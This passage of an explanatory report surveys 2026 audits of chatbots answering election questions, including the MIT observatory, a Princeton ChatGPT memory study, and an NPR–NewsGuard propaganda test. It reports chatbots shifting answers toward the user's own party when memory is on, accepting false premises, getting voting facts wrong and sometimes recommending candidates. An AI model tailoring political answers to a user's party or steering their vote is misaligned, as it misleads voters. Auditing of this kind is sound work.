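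The project, the LLM Election Observatory, asks several chatbots a fixed set of questions every few days (Abazorius, *Q&A*, 2026). The researchers vary what they tell the chatbot about the user, such as location or party, and compare the answers. This lets them see whether a chatbot treats a Democrat in one state differently from a Republican in another, and whether its answers change as the election gets closer. Podimata helped run a similar study in 2024 that collected 16 million responses (Fortune, 2025).

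The headline of Hsu's article added that the answers "can vary by user". Princeton researchers tested this on real accounts just before the midterms, in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same political questions twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two other AI models, which were not given the memory setting, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

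Memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. On that seven-point scale, the gap between answers with and without memory was about 0.1 points wider than the gap between two answers without memory. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

The Princeton team criticised audits like MIT's for querying models through a developer interface, which lacks the memory and other features of the products people use. That is a weakness if the aim is to learn what voters see. But the Princeton study covered one chatbot for four days, while MIT's method can follow several for months.

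For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published on 30 August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested the accuracy of six popular chatbots' answers about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July, they asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

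The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so some of the failures were muddled answers that included useful cautions. The chatbots failed to challenge a false story less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that such questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. It has a point about how typical the questions were, but NPR needed questions about propaganda to test how well the products resist it.

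Most voters also don't ask about foreign propaganda. For ordinary election questions, the results depend heavily on what the testers counted as a failure. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported that four leading chatbots failed on 90% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer could fail for bias or poor sourcing as well as inaccuracy, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. Local voting rules are an obvious place for mistakes because they differ by state, and often by county, and can change between elections, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). On 2 November McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, though ChatGPT almost never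 recommended candidates in the Princeton study.
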